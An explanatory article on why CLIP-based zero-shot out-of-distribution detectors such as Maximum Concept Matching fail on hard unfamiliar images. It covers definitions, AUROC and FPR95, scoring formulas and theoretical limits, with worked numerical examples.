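# Hard out-of-distribution images and why zero-shot detectors based on semantic matching fail on them

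## How vision-language models are used to detect unfamiliar images

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing when a picture belongs to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier, which should reject a selfie instead of labelling it as a dish. Pictures that do belong to one of the classes are in-distribution (ID). The term OOD detection dates from 2016 or 2017, and for some years researchers mostly built their detectors on classifiers they had trained on labelled photographs of the ID classes.

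Since 2021, much of the work has moved to vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. With such a model, a user can set up a classifier by typing in class names, and a detector can work from the same names. Researchers call this kind of detector zero-shot because it needs no labelled images of the ID classes. The underlying model is nearly always CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed papers from the leading conferences and found that they rarely used other vision-language models. That has changed little. The experiments in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection...* (2026) still use CLIP-B/16, one of the original versions, by default.

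### CLIP and classification by prompt

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in CLIP-B/16). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, which gives about a billion possible image-text combinations, only 32,768 of them correct. Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the correct combinations and lowered that of all the others. This placed images and text in a shared space, where a photograph of a tiger lies closer to text about tigers than to text about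 teapots.

This procedure does not involve a fixed set of classes. To classify a picture, the user writes each class name into a short prompt, such as "A photo of a dalmatian", and runs the prompts through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder. The predicted class is the one whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. A softmax function can then turn the similarities into positive numbers that add up to one, like probabilities. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 object classes, the best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues chose the right class 76.2% of the time. This matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an established image classifier, although CLIP used none of the 1.28 million labelled images in ImageNet's training set.

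The wording of the prompt matters because the system receives the class list only as text. ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for the construction crane and the bird, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Putting the class name into the template "A photo of a" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the name alone, and averaging over 80 different templates added another 3.5 points.

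This procedure has no option for an unknown image, however, because the softmax values always add up to one over the listed classes and CLIP picks the class with the highest value. Given a photograph of a boat and the list airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, it returns one of the six. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* that CLIP in its original form has no way to reject every class on the list.

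### What counts as out-of-distribution

Under the older definition, an image is OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the model's training images. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) still takes this approach, defining test data as in-distribution when inputs and labels have the same joint distribution in training and testing. This works well enough for a classifier trained on a labelled dataset of ten kinds of animal, where a car is OOD because the dataset contained no cars.

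Miyai and colleagues conclude that neither CLIP's pre-training data nor its ability to generalise can determine which images are out-of-distribution (OOD). To collect CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, Radford and colleagues searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. The queries included every entry in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and supplies ImageNet's classes. Almost any object that a benchmark treats as unknown was therefore one of the search terms.

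*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines the ID classes as the class names the user supplies for the task, and an image is OOD if it belongs to none of them. For example, one of the benchmarks in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) lists the dalmatian but not the Great Pyrenees, a large white dog. CLIP's training data very probably includes both breeds. A photograph of a Great Pyrenees is OOD in this benchmark only because the breed's name is missing from the list, and it would become ID if the user added the name, without any change to the model.

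The number of CLIP training images varies widely between classes, and the cap of 20,000 pairs per query is a poor guide to it. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examines the query statistics of MetaCLIP, a later model with a similarly designed training set. The average query had about 1,200 images, and more than half had fewer than 50. CLIP's training set may therefore well include thousands of pictures of a popular dog breed but only a few dozen of an obscure fungus.

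In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts occur in several large pre-training datasets and compared the counts with the performance of models trained on them. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each tenfold increase in examples brought roughly the same improvement. The trend held even after they removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from one training set. For the rare ImageNet class "night snake", Parashar and colleagues report that CLIP gets fewer than 10% of images right, against 60 to 80% for ImageNet as a whole. The model behind a detector may therefore be very familiar with some classes outside the ID list and barely recognise some of the classes on it. Even genuine images of those poorly recognised ID classes will match their own names poorly.

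The term "zero-shot" is slightly misleading in OOD detection. In older work on image recognition, it referred to classes that a model had never seen. In OOD detection, it means only that the detector uses no ID images, and Miyai and colleagues apply it even to methods that first train on other image collections.

The literature also distinguishes semantic shift from covariate shift. In semantic shift, the image shows a class that is not on the list. In covariate shift, the image's appearance changes but its class does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned from daytime photographs and has to work at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, so an image can undergo either, both or neither. Under the class-list definition,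 only semantic shift makes an image OOD. A blurry photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) put it in *OpenOOD v1.5*, and a good detector should accept it if "dog" is on the list.

Researchers call a whole test set near-OOD if its classes are close to the ID classes and far-OOD if they are clearly different, but they draw the line in different places. *OpenOOD* (2022) defines a near-OOD set as one that differs from the ID images only in class, and a far-OOD set as one that also looks obviously different in style. For the later version of that benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found ImageNet's 1,000 classes too varied for a division by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. They classified iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as far-OOD, while *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection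 with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as near-OOD.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector gives each image a score and compares it with a threshold. In the convention of Ming and colleagues, the detector accepts an image as in-distribution (ID) if its score is at or above the threshold and rejects it otherwise. The first attempts with CLIP relied on extra words for what the unknown images might show, but Ming and colleagues used only the class names. Their score, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), is the largest softmax value over those names, and it remains the standard baseline. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) summarises the idea behind MCM, which is that an ID image should match at least one class name strongly.

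The usual threshold accepts 95% of ID images. A zero-shot detector can score images from class names alone, but setting its threshold for a chosen acceptance rate requires a sample of ID images, which don't need labels.

Two measures dominate the published results, and a small example with invented scores shows how both work.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.92, 0.85, 0.78, 0.66, 0.41 |
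| Five easy OOD images | 0.52, 0.45, 0.35, 0.22, 0.10 |
| Five hard OOD images | 0.88, 0.80, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves, but with so few images it is easier to count pairs. Five ID images and five easy OOD images make 25 pairs. The top four ID images each score higher than all five OOD images, which accounts for 20 pairs. The ID image at 0.41 scores higher than three OOD images and lower than the other two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 92%. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50% on average.

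FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Here the threshold must drop to 0.41 to accept all five ID images, because accepting four would be only 80%. The detector then also accepts the OOD images that scored 0.52 and 0.45, so FPR95 is 40%. Lower is better, and random scores would give about 95%.

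Now the hard OOD images replace the easy ones, and the ID images stay the same. From the highest score to the lowest, the ID images outscore five, four, three, three and one of the OOD images. That makes 16 of 25 comparisons, an AUROC of 64%. The threshold stays at 0.41 because it depends only on the ID images, but four of the five OOD images now score above it, so FPR95 doubles to 80%.

AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, while FPR95 describes the detector at a single threshold. The weakest ID images largely determine FPR95, because the threshold has to be low enough to accept 95% of ID images. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still accept many OOD images. When Ming and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the ID list, MCM averaged an AUROC of 94.5% over four OOD datasets, but its average FPR95 was 32.6%, so it accepted roughly one OOD image in three. With a list of car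 models and the same four datasets, which are mostly scenery, textures and wildlife, AUROC was 99.9% and FPR95 was below 0.1%.

FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers differ on which class they count as positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, while Ming and colleagues count ID images, as do Li and colleagues in their survey of CLIP-based detectors. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes what FPR95 measures. Under Zhang and colleagues' convention, FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images.

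The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If a detector rejects an ID image, a person may have to look at a picture that the system could have handled. If it accepts an OOD image, the classification step gives the image the name of the closest class. No later step flags the error, because the detector accepted the image for matching a class name well. Li and colleagues give the example of a driving system that mistakes an unidentified obstacle for an ordinary object instead of alerting the driver.

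MCM makes this mistake much more often on some unknown images than on others. In Noda and colleagues' comparison, which used the same list of 1,000 ImageNet classes each time, its AUROC is 90.5% on ordinary OOD sets and 63.7% on hard ones.

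## What makes an out-of-distribution image hard

Because the model and the class list stay the same, MCM's drop in AUROC on the hard sets must come from the unknown images. Researchers call the images that cause this drop "hard", "near-OOD", "ID-like" or "hard to distinguish", and they don't always mean the same thing by these terms.

Bai, Han and colleagues use "hard" in two senses in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In their example, where husky is an ID class, a cat is an easy OOD image and a wolf is a hard one because wolves are closely related to dogs. To produce hard examples for training, however, they take 256 random crops of an ID photograph and keep the 32 that match its class name least well. Such a crop may show only a patch of snow or the tip of a tail, and it is hard because it comes from a picture of an ID class.

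### Five meanings of "hard"

An OOD image may be hard because its class is closely related to an ID class, as with Noda and colleagues' dalmatian and Great Pyrenees. But we can infer little about how a particular image looks from this relation between classes. A sea horse and a goldfish are both fish, but photographs of them have little in common.

An image can instead look like ID images even though its class is distant from theirs. A string mop can look like a komondor, a sheepdog with a corded coat. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) separates perceptual similarity (how alike two images look) from semantic similarity (how alike the things in them are). It defines near-OOD images as ones that look like ID images but differ in meaning, and far-OOD images as ones that differ in both respects. The scheme takes an image's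 meaning from its class label, so it doesn't account for how closely related two classes are. If dalmatian is the only ID class, a Great Pyrenees and a mop both count only as having a different label. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) also defines near-OOD by visual similarity, but it lists fine-grained OOD as a separate type.

Some hard images share only a background, an object or a body part with an ID class. A garden chair on a lawn has the same background as many photographs of dogs, and *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) uses the dog class to illustrate how such correlations affect a model's predictions. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) give the example of an ocean scene with a dog (ID) and a shark (OOD).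 A conventional classifier relied on the dog and predicted with 52.9% confidence. Their method, which splits the image into parts and classifies each one, lowered the confidence to 20.8%.

Dai and colleagues also checked whether the combination of classes their method found in each test image had occurred in the training images. In a far-OOD set, 67.9% of the images produced a combination that had not. Images from a near-OOD set produced familiar combinations more often, which the researchers attribute to these images having parts that resemble those of ID classes.

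"Hard" can also mean that a particular detector scores the image like an ID image, for whatever reason. *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes hard-to-distinguish images as close to one ID class and far from the others, which gives them a high score. Error rates measure this kind of hardness, and kinship, resemblance and shared content are possible causes of it.

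How hard an image is can depend on the detector, even when the images and the model stay the same. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) compared MCM with MaxLogit, which uses the highest similarity directly, without a softmax. With the 200 bird species of the CUB-200 dataset as the ID list, FPR95 was 23% for MCM and 2% for MaxLogit. On ImageNet, MCM did better. The ID images can also cause the difficulty. If they match no class name clearly, an unknown image can score like an ID image without resembling one. MCM came close to chance for this reason when the ID images were satellite pictures or line drawings.

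Finally, an image may be hard because it has no covariate shift that a detector could use. If the ID and OOD images come from different collections, a detector may be able to separate them by resolution or framing without recognising what they show. Noda and colleagues therefore took both from ImageNet. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) took its unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its images range from fried eggs to capacitors. If the ID classes were dog breeds, a capacitor image from this set would be easy to reject even though it would have no covariate shift. An ink drawing of a Great Pyrenees is the opposite case, because the breed is closely related to the dalmatian but the style differs from that of the ID photographs.

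Outside OOD detection, "hard sample" usually means an image from a known class that is difficult for a model. *OODBench* (2026) lists blurred or partly hidden objects, rare classes, and similar categories such as dogs and wolves. The last example is nearly the same as Bai and colleagues' husky and wolf. If both animals are known classes, telling them apart is a classification problem. It becomes an OOD problem only when one of them is not a known class.

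### Detection failures, labelling errors and unclear classes

A high score for a supposedly OOD image is a mistake only if the image shows none of the listed classes. Benchmarks usually decide this from the image's label, but while building ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues found many classes for which the label is not enough.

The simplest case is "pastry dough", which an earlier test set, ImageNet-O, includes as an unknown class although "dough" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A detector that accepts an image of pastry dough is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Broader classes need a decision for each image. "Frozen dessert" covers both sorbet and ice cream, but only ice cream is an ImageNet class. WordNet could in principle reveal such overlaps, but it is incomplete. For example, it does not place cattle under herbivores, although the "herbivore" class contains pictures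 of cattle.

The violin is an ImageNet class, but the viola, a larger instrument, is not. According to Yang and colleagues, people can hardly tell the two apart unless they see them side by side. Some images labelled "viola" may therefore be mislabelled violins. Others do show violas, but often nothing in the image indicates the instrument's size. In those cases, a detector that works from the image alone cannot be expected to reject the viola.

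Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that some benchmarks include practically undetectable OOD images because semantic shift is vaguely defined. Even a small share of such images limits the best possible result. If 10% of the OOD images are indistinguishable from ID images and a detector separates all the others perfectly, its overall AUROC is 95%, because it can do no better than chance on the indistinguishable ones. Its FPR95 is about 9.5%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts about 95% of the indistinguishable OOD images.

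Some images treated as OOD also fit a class on the list. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) treats "basin" as unknown, while "lakeside" is an ImageNet class. The two are far apart in WordNet, but many of their images show the same kind of scene and could carry either label. Nearly every picture in the class "Aqualung" (a type of breathing apparatus) shows a diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is an ImageNet class. The label "Aqualung" is correct but incomplete, so these pictures are ID under the class-list definition. The ocean scene with the dog and the shark is also ID if "dog" is on the list, although Dai and colleagues treat it as an anomaly.

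The last doubtful case is a cat when the only ID classes are "dog" and "vehicle". Yang and colleagues note that a classifier trained on these two classes may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. The cat would then be an unfamiliar kind of animal rather than a new class, which they call a semantically grounded covariate shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines ID much more narrowly. If a classifier is trained on certain breeds of dog and cat, it counts the missing breeds as OOD.

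Both positions depend on what a classifier learned from its training images, but a zero-shot detector is given only the class names. Since the user wrote "dog" and not "animal", the cat is OOD and every breed of dog is ID. Accepting the cat is a detection failure, though an understandable one, because a cat resembles a dog much more than it does a vehicle. If the user meant to include all animals, the list of names is wrong.

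Accepting an image can reasonably be called a detection failure if a careful person, given the picture and the list of classes, would say that the picture shows none of them. The images of the Great Pyrenees and the cat meet this condition. The images of pastry dough and the divers do not, because they show a listed class. For many images of violas, the person could not tell whether the picture shows a listed class.

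Some researchers avoid the question by studying failure detection instead, where an image counts as ID if the model classifies it correctly and as OOD if it does not. A dalmatian that the model mistakes for another breed counts as OOD, even though dalmatian is on the class list. This is useful for catching errors, but the user cannot use it to tell whether an image shows something new.

### Measuring hardness

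WordNet distance measures how closely two classes are related. WordNet links each noun to broader terms, and two classes are close if a short path connects them. Noda and colleagues use only the nearest link, which places ImageNet's 1,000 classes under 558 parent terms, and they divide the classes under each parent between the ID and OOD lists. Some classes still have no sibling on the other list because they are alone under their parent. If every parent had at least two classes, there would be at least 1,116 classes, so at least 116 parents must have only one.

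*Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses WordNet similarity to decide which classes should count as ID, and suggests a better measure of semantic distance as a possible improvement. WordNet distances also aren't based on the images. Every image in a class has the same distance, and basins are far from lakesides.

The distance between an unknown image's embedding and that of the closest ID image indicates how similar the two look. Yang and colleagues measured this distance with a network trained on photographs without class labels, and found that detectors generally did better on more distant images. Mukhoti and colleagues used LPIPS, which compares how several layers of a network respond to two images and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. Both distances depend on the network that produces them. Mukhoti and colleagues complain that "near"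 and "far" have no model-independent measure. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* defines both terms by distance in feature space, which also depends on the model.

OOD images that are close to the ID images by one measure can still be fairly easy for a detector that uses another. De la Jara and colleagues set a threshold on CLIP image similarity that accepted 95% of ImageNet images. It also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images in four traditional OOD sources, and one picture in the Places dataset duplicated an ImageNet image. Yet in Ming and colleagues' test with 100 ImageNet classes, MCM ranked most images from the same four sources below the ID images.

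Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, use CLIP to sort whole datasets into near, mid and far groups. They calculate four distances from the ID dataset:

- The Fréchet distance compares the average and the spread of the two sets of image embeddings.
- The Kernel Inception Distance compares similarities within each set with similarities between the sets.
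- The image-centroid distance runs from each OOD image to the closest ID class average.
- The text distance is one minus the image's highest cosine similarity to an ID class name.

They average the last two over all the images in a dataset, put the four distances on a common scale and use a clustering algorithm to form the groups. The table gives three of the distances for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Lower values mean closer.

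| Images | Fréchet distance | Image-centroid distance | Text distance | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.003 | 0.63 | 0.72 | ID |
| CIFAR-100, other object classes | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.79 | near |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.77 | mid |
| Places365, scenes | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.83 | far |

Which dataset is farthest away depends on the distance used. The house numbers are farthest by Fréchet distance, and the scenes are farthest by the other two. By the text distance, house numbers are closer to CIFAR-10's class names, such as "airplane" and "frog", than the objects in CIFAR-100 are. A dataset's group also depends on the ID dataset. The house numbers move from mid to far when TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes, replaces CIFAR-10.

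The text distance is also the least stable. Across three versions of CLIP, the other three distances ranked the datasets similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The text distance had an average correlation of 0.58, and one correlation was −0.33, so the order partly reversed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore advise against using the text distance alone, but detectors based on semantic matching depend on this kind of similarity between images and class names.

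Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that CLIP distance can fail as a measure of difficulty because CLIP may compress the differences that matter. CLIP is poor at telling apart aircraft variants, flower species and car models, and models of its type represent an object's category better than its defects. Images of scratched machine parts may therefore be close in CLIP distance to images of undamaged ones.

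The other problem is that difficulty depends on the cues a classifier uses. A classifier that relies on texture, colour or background may be confident about images that CLIP places far away, if they share those cues with an ID class. Images that are near in CLIP space can be easy for a classifier if a small change in its cues moves them away from every ID class. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier showed that their groups are stable, but did not compare them with detector performance. They suggest doing so by grouping datasets according to detector performance on separate models and checking whether the groups match. However, mislabelled and ambiguous images would tend to collect among the hardest in a ranking by performance.

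Their experiments used conventional classifiers. When the detector is itself based on CLIP, the distance is computed with the same encoders as the detector's score. If CLIP cannot distinguish scratched parts from clean ones, the distance correctly predicts that the detector will perform poorly, but the prediction is partly circular. For a single image, the text distance is one minus the similarity that MaxLogit uses as its score, so a small text distance is equivalent to a high MaxLogit score.

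## Matching images to class names, and why hard images pass

MCM uses the same similarities as MaxLogit, but its score depends on how much the highest similarity exceeds the others. An image that matches every class name about equally gets a low score. A hard image usually matches one name better than the rest, as an ID image does, so it also gets a high score.

### How MCM computes its score

Ming and colleagues write each of the K class names into the prompt "this is a photo of a". If s₁ to s_K are the image's cosine similarities to these prompts and s_max is the largest of them, the score is

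MCM = exp(s_max / τ) / [exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ)]

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences between the similarities affect the score. Classification with CLIP commonly uses a temperature of 0.01, which turns small differences in similarity into large differences in score. Ming and colleagues use 1, which leaves all scores close to 1/K. This closeness is not a problem, because detection only requires ID images to score higher than OOD images.

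The example below uses invented similarities and a list of three classes: dalmatian, Siamese cat and teapot.

| Image | Similarities to the three names | MCM at τ = 1 | MCM at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian (ID) | 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.354 | 0.9996 |
| Dalmatian beside a Siamese cat (ID) | 0.30, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.348 | 0.953 |
| Great Pyrenees (hard OOD) | 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.349 | 0.997 |
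| Brick wall (far OOD) | 0.19, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.336 | 0.576 |

The brick wall has the lowest score at both temperatures. The Great Pyrenees scores only slightly below the first dalmatian, and the difference almost disappears at the lower temperature. The Great Pyrenees also scores above the second dalmatian, because the cat in that picture raises the denominator. Any threshold low enough to accept both ID images therefore accepts the Great Pyrenees too.

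At high temperatures, the formula has a simple approximation, which De la Jara and colleagues derive:

MCM ≈ 1/K + (s_max − s_mean) / (Kτ)

Here s_mean is the average of the K similarities. For the first dalmatian, s_max exceeds s_mean by 0.06, so the approximation gives 0.353. Ranking images by s_max − s_mean instead of by MCM changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on De la Jara and colleagues' main benchmarks. The approximation also explains why the exact temperature τ matters little once it is high enough, since changing τ then rescales all the differences without changing their order. When Ming and colleagues raised τ from 1 to 10, performance stayed about the same.

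Adding the same amount to every similarity leaves MCM unchanged. A picture with similarities of 0.19, 0.11 and 0.09 would get the same score as the first dalmatian, although its best match is no better than the brick wall's. De la Jara and colleagues call the highest similarity the level and its lead over the other classes the sharpness. MCM measures only sharpness, which is why it did so much worse than MaxLogit on the list of 200 bird species, where level alone separated nearly all the ID and OOD images.

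De la Jara and colleagues combine level and sharpness with the MCM score. They rank each image on all three against a sample of unlabelled ID images and keep the lowest rank. Over five benchmark tasks, this reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. The method helps with images that are unusual in one respect. The Great Pyrenees in the example is close to the dalmatian in both level and sharpness, so it would probably still pass.

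### What the softmax theorem proves

Ming and colleagues also prove a theorem about the softmax that compares MCM's false positive rate with that of s_max used directly. The theorem assumes that, for OOD images, all the similarities except the highest are nearly equal, meaning that the largest of them exceeds their average by less than some constant δ. This assumption is justified partly by geometry, since CLIP's training tends to spread vectors evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where such points are about equally far from one another.

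Under this assumption, MCM accepts no more OOD images than s_max does if the temperature is above

T = λ(K − 1)(λ₀ + δ − s₂) / (Kλ − 1)

where λ is MCM's threshold, λ₀ is the threshold for s_max and s₂ is the second-highest similarity. Ming and colleagues estimated these values for 100 ImageNet classes, with iNaturalist as the OOD set. With λ ≈ 0.011, λ₀ ≈ 0.26, δ ≈ 0.03 and s₂ ≈ 0.23, T is about 0.65, so their temperature of 1 is high enough. The check is sensitive to rounding, however. A threshold of 0.0106 also rounds to 0.011, but it gives a T of 1.05. Raising the temperature does not guarantee success either, because λ then moves closer to 1/K, which increases T.

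In the experiments, the benefit of the softmax depended on the class list. It reduced FPR95 by 22.6 points in the test with 100 classes and iNaturalist. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it reduced average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 69.1% to 42.7%. But on a list of pet breeds, it raised the average from 0.14% to 1.70%, so the theorem's condition cannot have held there.

The theorem gives little assurance that a detector will reject hard images. Its assumption doesn't limit the highest similarity, and hard images are hard because that similarity is high. In the worked example, the second-highest similarity exceeds the average of the lower two by 0.01 for both the Great Pyrenees and the first dalmatian. The conclusion also only compares the detector with the unscaled score, so a detector that accepts 80% of the hard images satisfies it if the unscaled score accepts 85%.

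### A limit on every score built from the similarities

No choice of temperature can separate two images whose similarities are the same. The argument is short:

1. Once the model, the prompts and the class list are fixed, the score depends on an image only through its K similarities.
2. Two images with the same similarities therefore get the same score, whatever else differs between them.
3. Some OOD images have the same similarities as ID images, or nearly the same.
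4. No threshold or formula applied to the similarities can reliably separate these images.

The first two steps follow from how the score works. The third is an empirical claim, and how often it is true depends on the class list and the unknown images.

If the ID and OOD distributions of the similarities are known, their overlap gives a precise bound on detection performance. Let m be the probability mass the two distributions share, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Any rule that uses only the similarities and accepts 95% of ID images must accept at least a fraction m − 0.05 of OOD images, and no score computed from the similarities can have an AUROC above 1 − m²/2. With m = 0.6, FPR95 is at least 55% and AUROC is at most 82%. These limits also apply to a neural network trained on the similarities.

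A detector's own results are not enough to determine the bound, because its formula may not use all the available information. MCM's AUROC of 63.7% on Noda and colleagues' hard sets is compatible with a large overlap, but also with a smaller one, in which case a better formula could score higher.

The number of classes also affects how much information the similarities keep. With three class names, the similarities reduce an image vector of 512 numbers to three and lose most of its content. With 1,000 names, as in ImageNet, there are more similarities than numbers in the vector, so one could reconstruct the whole vector from them if the text vectors point in enough different directions. MCM still loses a great deal, because at a temperature of 1 it reduces the 1,000 similarities to little more than the difference between the highest and the average.

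*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies how overlap affects detectors that learn from labelled ID images. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm, given only ID training data, approaches the lowest error its class of models allows as the amount of data grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

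The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows why overlap can make this impossible. Even if some models make no errors on ID images and others make none on OOD images (for example, by rejecting everything), no single model can do both when the two distributions overlap. The best compromise depends on how common OOD images are, which ID training data can't reveal.

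Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends this result to a weaker definition of learnability. It also gives an algorithm that works if each ID distribution occupies a convex region (one without dents or holes) that contains no OOD images. However, Fang and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection is learnable when ID and OOD images clearly differ in both class and style.

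These theorems do not directly limit MCM, which learns nothing from ID images and uses a fixed formula. They also cover whole families of distributions, while a benchmark tests only a few. The overlap they consider is between the inputs themselves, but two images can look quite different and still have the same similarities to a short list of class names.

### How ID and OOD similarities differ on average

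Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, examined how CLIP's similarities differ between ID and OOD images. They used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the ID list and the same four OOD sets as Ming and colleagues. Their detector extends MCM with prompts for unknown content, such as "an unrelated object". These prompts appear only in the score's denominator, so an OOD image that matches one gets a lower score.

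They describe three properties:

- An ID image is on average more similar to the name of its own class than to the best-matching wrong name.
- The highest similarity to any ID class name is on average higher for ID images than for OOD images.
- The difference between this highest similarity and the similarity to an OOD prompt is also higher on average for ID images.

All three properties compare averages, which can differ even when most individual values overlap. Suppose the highest similarity averages 0.28 for ID images and 0.27 for hard OOD images, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. The second property holds, but AUROC is only 59% and FPR95 is 91%. The first property likewise holds on average for ImageNet, although CLIP-B/16 chooses the wrong class for about a third of the images.

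Lee and colleagues say that the third property gives better separation than the second, but this doesn't follow from the inequality. Their score distributions support the claim for the four OOD sets, where the scores of ID and OOD images overlap less once the OOD prompts are included. None of these sets was built to be close to ImageNet's classes, so the results don't show how much of the improvement would remain on hard images. Even among these sets, FPR95 was 47% on Textures, whose images of surfaces and patterns lie close to the ID images in a two-dimensional map of CLIP's image vectors.

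CLIP did better than conventional classifiers trained on ImageNet, with an average AUROC of 92.6% against 87.8% for the best conventional detector. But Lee and colleagues formally claim only that a vision-language detector does at least as well as the worse of an image-only and a text-only detector. This is a very weak claim, because a text-only detector never receives the image.

Lee and colleagues tested robustness by adding noise and blur to both ID and OOD images. AUROC changed little under Gaussian noise and most kinds of blur, even when these were severe. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, caused a larger but often moderate drop. They attribute this stability to CLIP's reliance on high-level content. That reliance may be a disadvantage with hard images that visibly differ from an ID class only in a small detail, but their experiments did not test this.

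The detector was more sensitive to text. Lee and colleagues replaced words in the ID prompts with synonyms, paraphrased whole prompts and changed the sentence structure, while keeping the OOD prompts the same. AUROC tended to fall as the new prompts got farther from the originals in CLIP's text space (correlation about −0.42). Distance accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in AUROC, and a small change in wording can affect AUROC more than a large one.

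Lee and colleagues also call the detector vulnerable to disruptive changes such as typing errors and deliberate manipulation. Their evidence is indirect, because the experiments varied the length and vocabulary of the OOD prompts but included no attacks. Prompts of moderate length worked best on iNaturalist, and longer prompts could hurt performance on Textures.

The choice of OOD prompts can also hurt performance on ID images. When the ID classes were breeds of pet, adding "a photo of a pet" as an OOD prompt clearly reduced performance, and general terms for food, birds and dogs had the same effect. This is probably because a photograph of a beagle is also a photograph of a pet, so the extra prompt lowers the score of an image that the detector should accept. Averaging several templates for the ID prompts is safer. With a larger version of CLIP, Ming and colleagues reduced average FPR95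 on ImageNet from 38.2% to 35.2% by using five templates, which worked slightly better than using 80.

### Why CLIP's similarities are coarse

CLIP's training only weakly rewards learning fine distinctions. In each training step, an image has to match its own caption better than 32,767 others, nearly all of which describe something else. Recognising a large white dog is probably enough to match a photograph of a Great Pyrenees to its caption in most batches. CLIP is weak at distinguishing aircraft variants, flower species and car models, which fits this explanation. If two breeds have similar image vectors, an image of one will also match the name of the other.

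Another possible cause is the gap between image and text embeddings. CLIP places both in the same space, but *GP-Adapter* (2026) shows that they form separate clusters with a systematic offset. The text vector for "dalmatian" is therefore not at the centre of the image embeddings of dalmatians, although MCM treats it as a typical example of the class.

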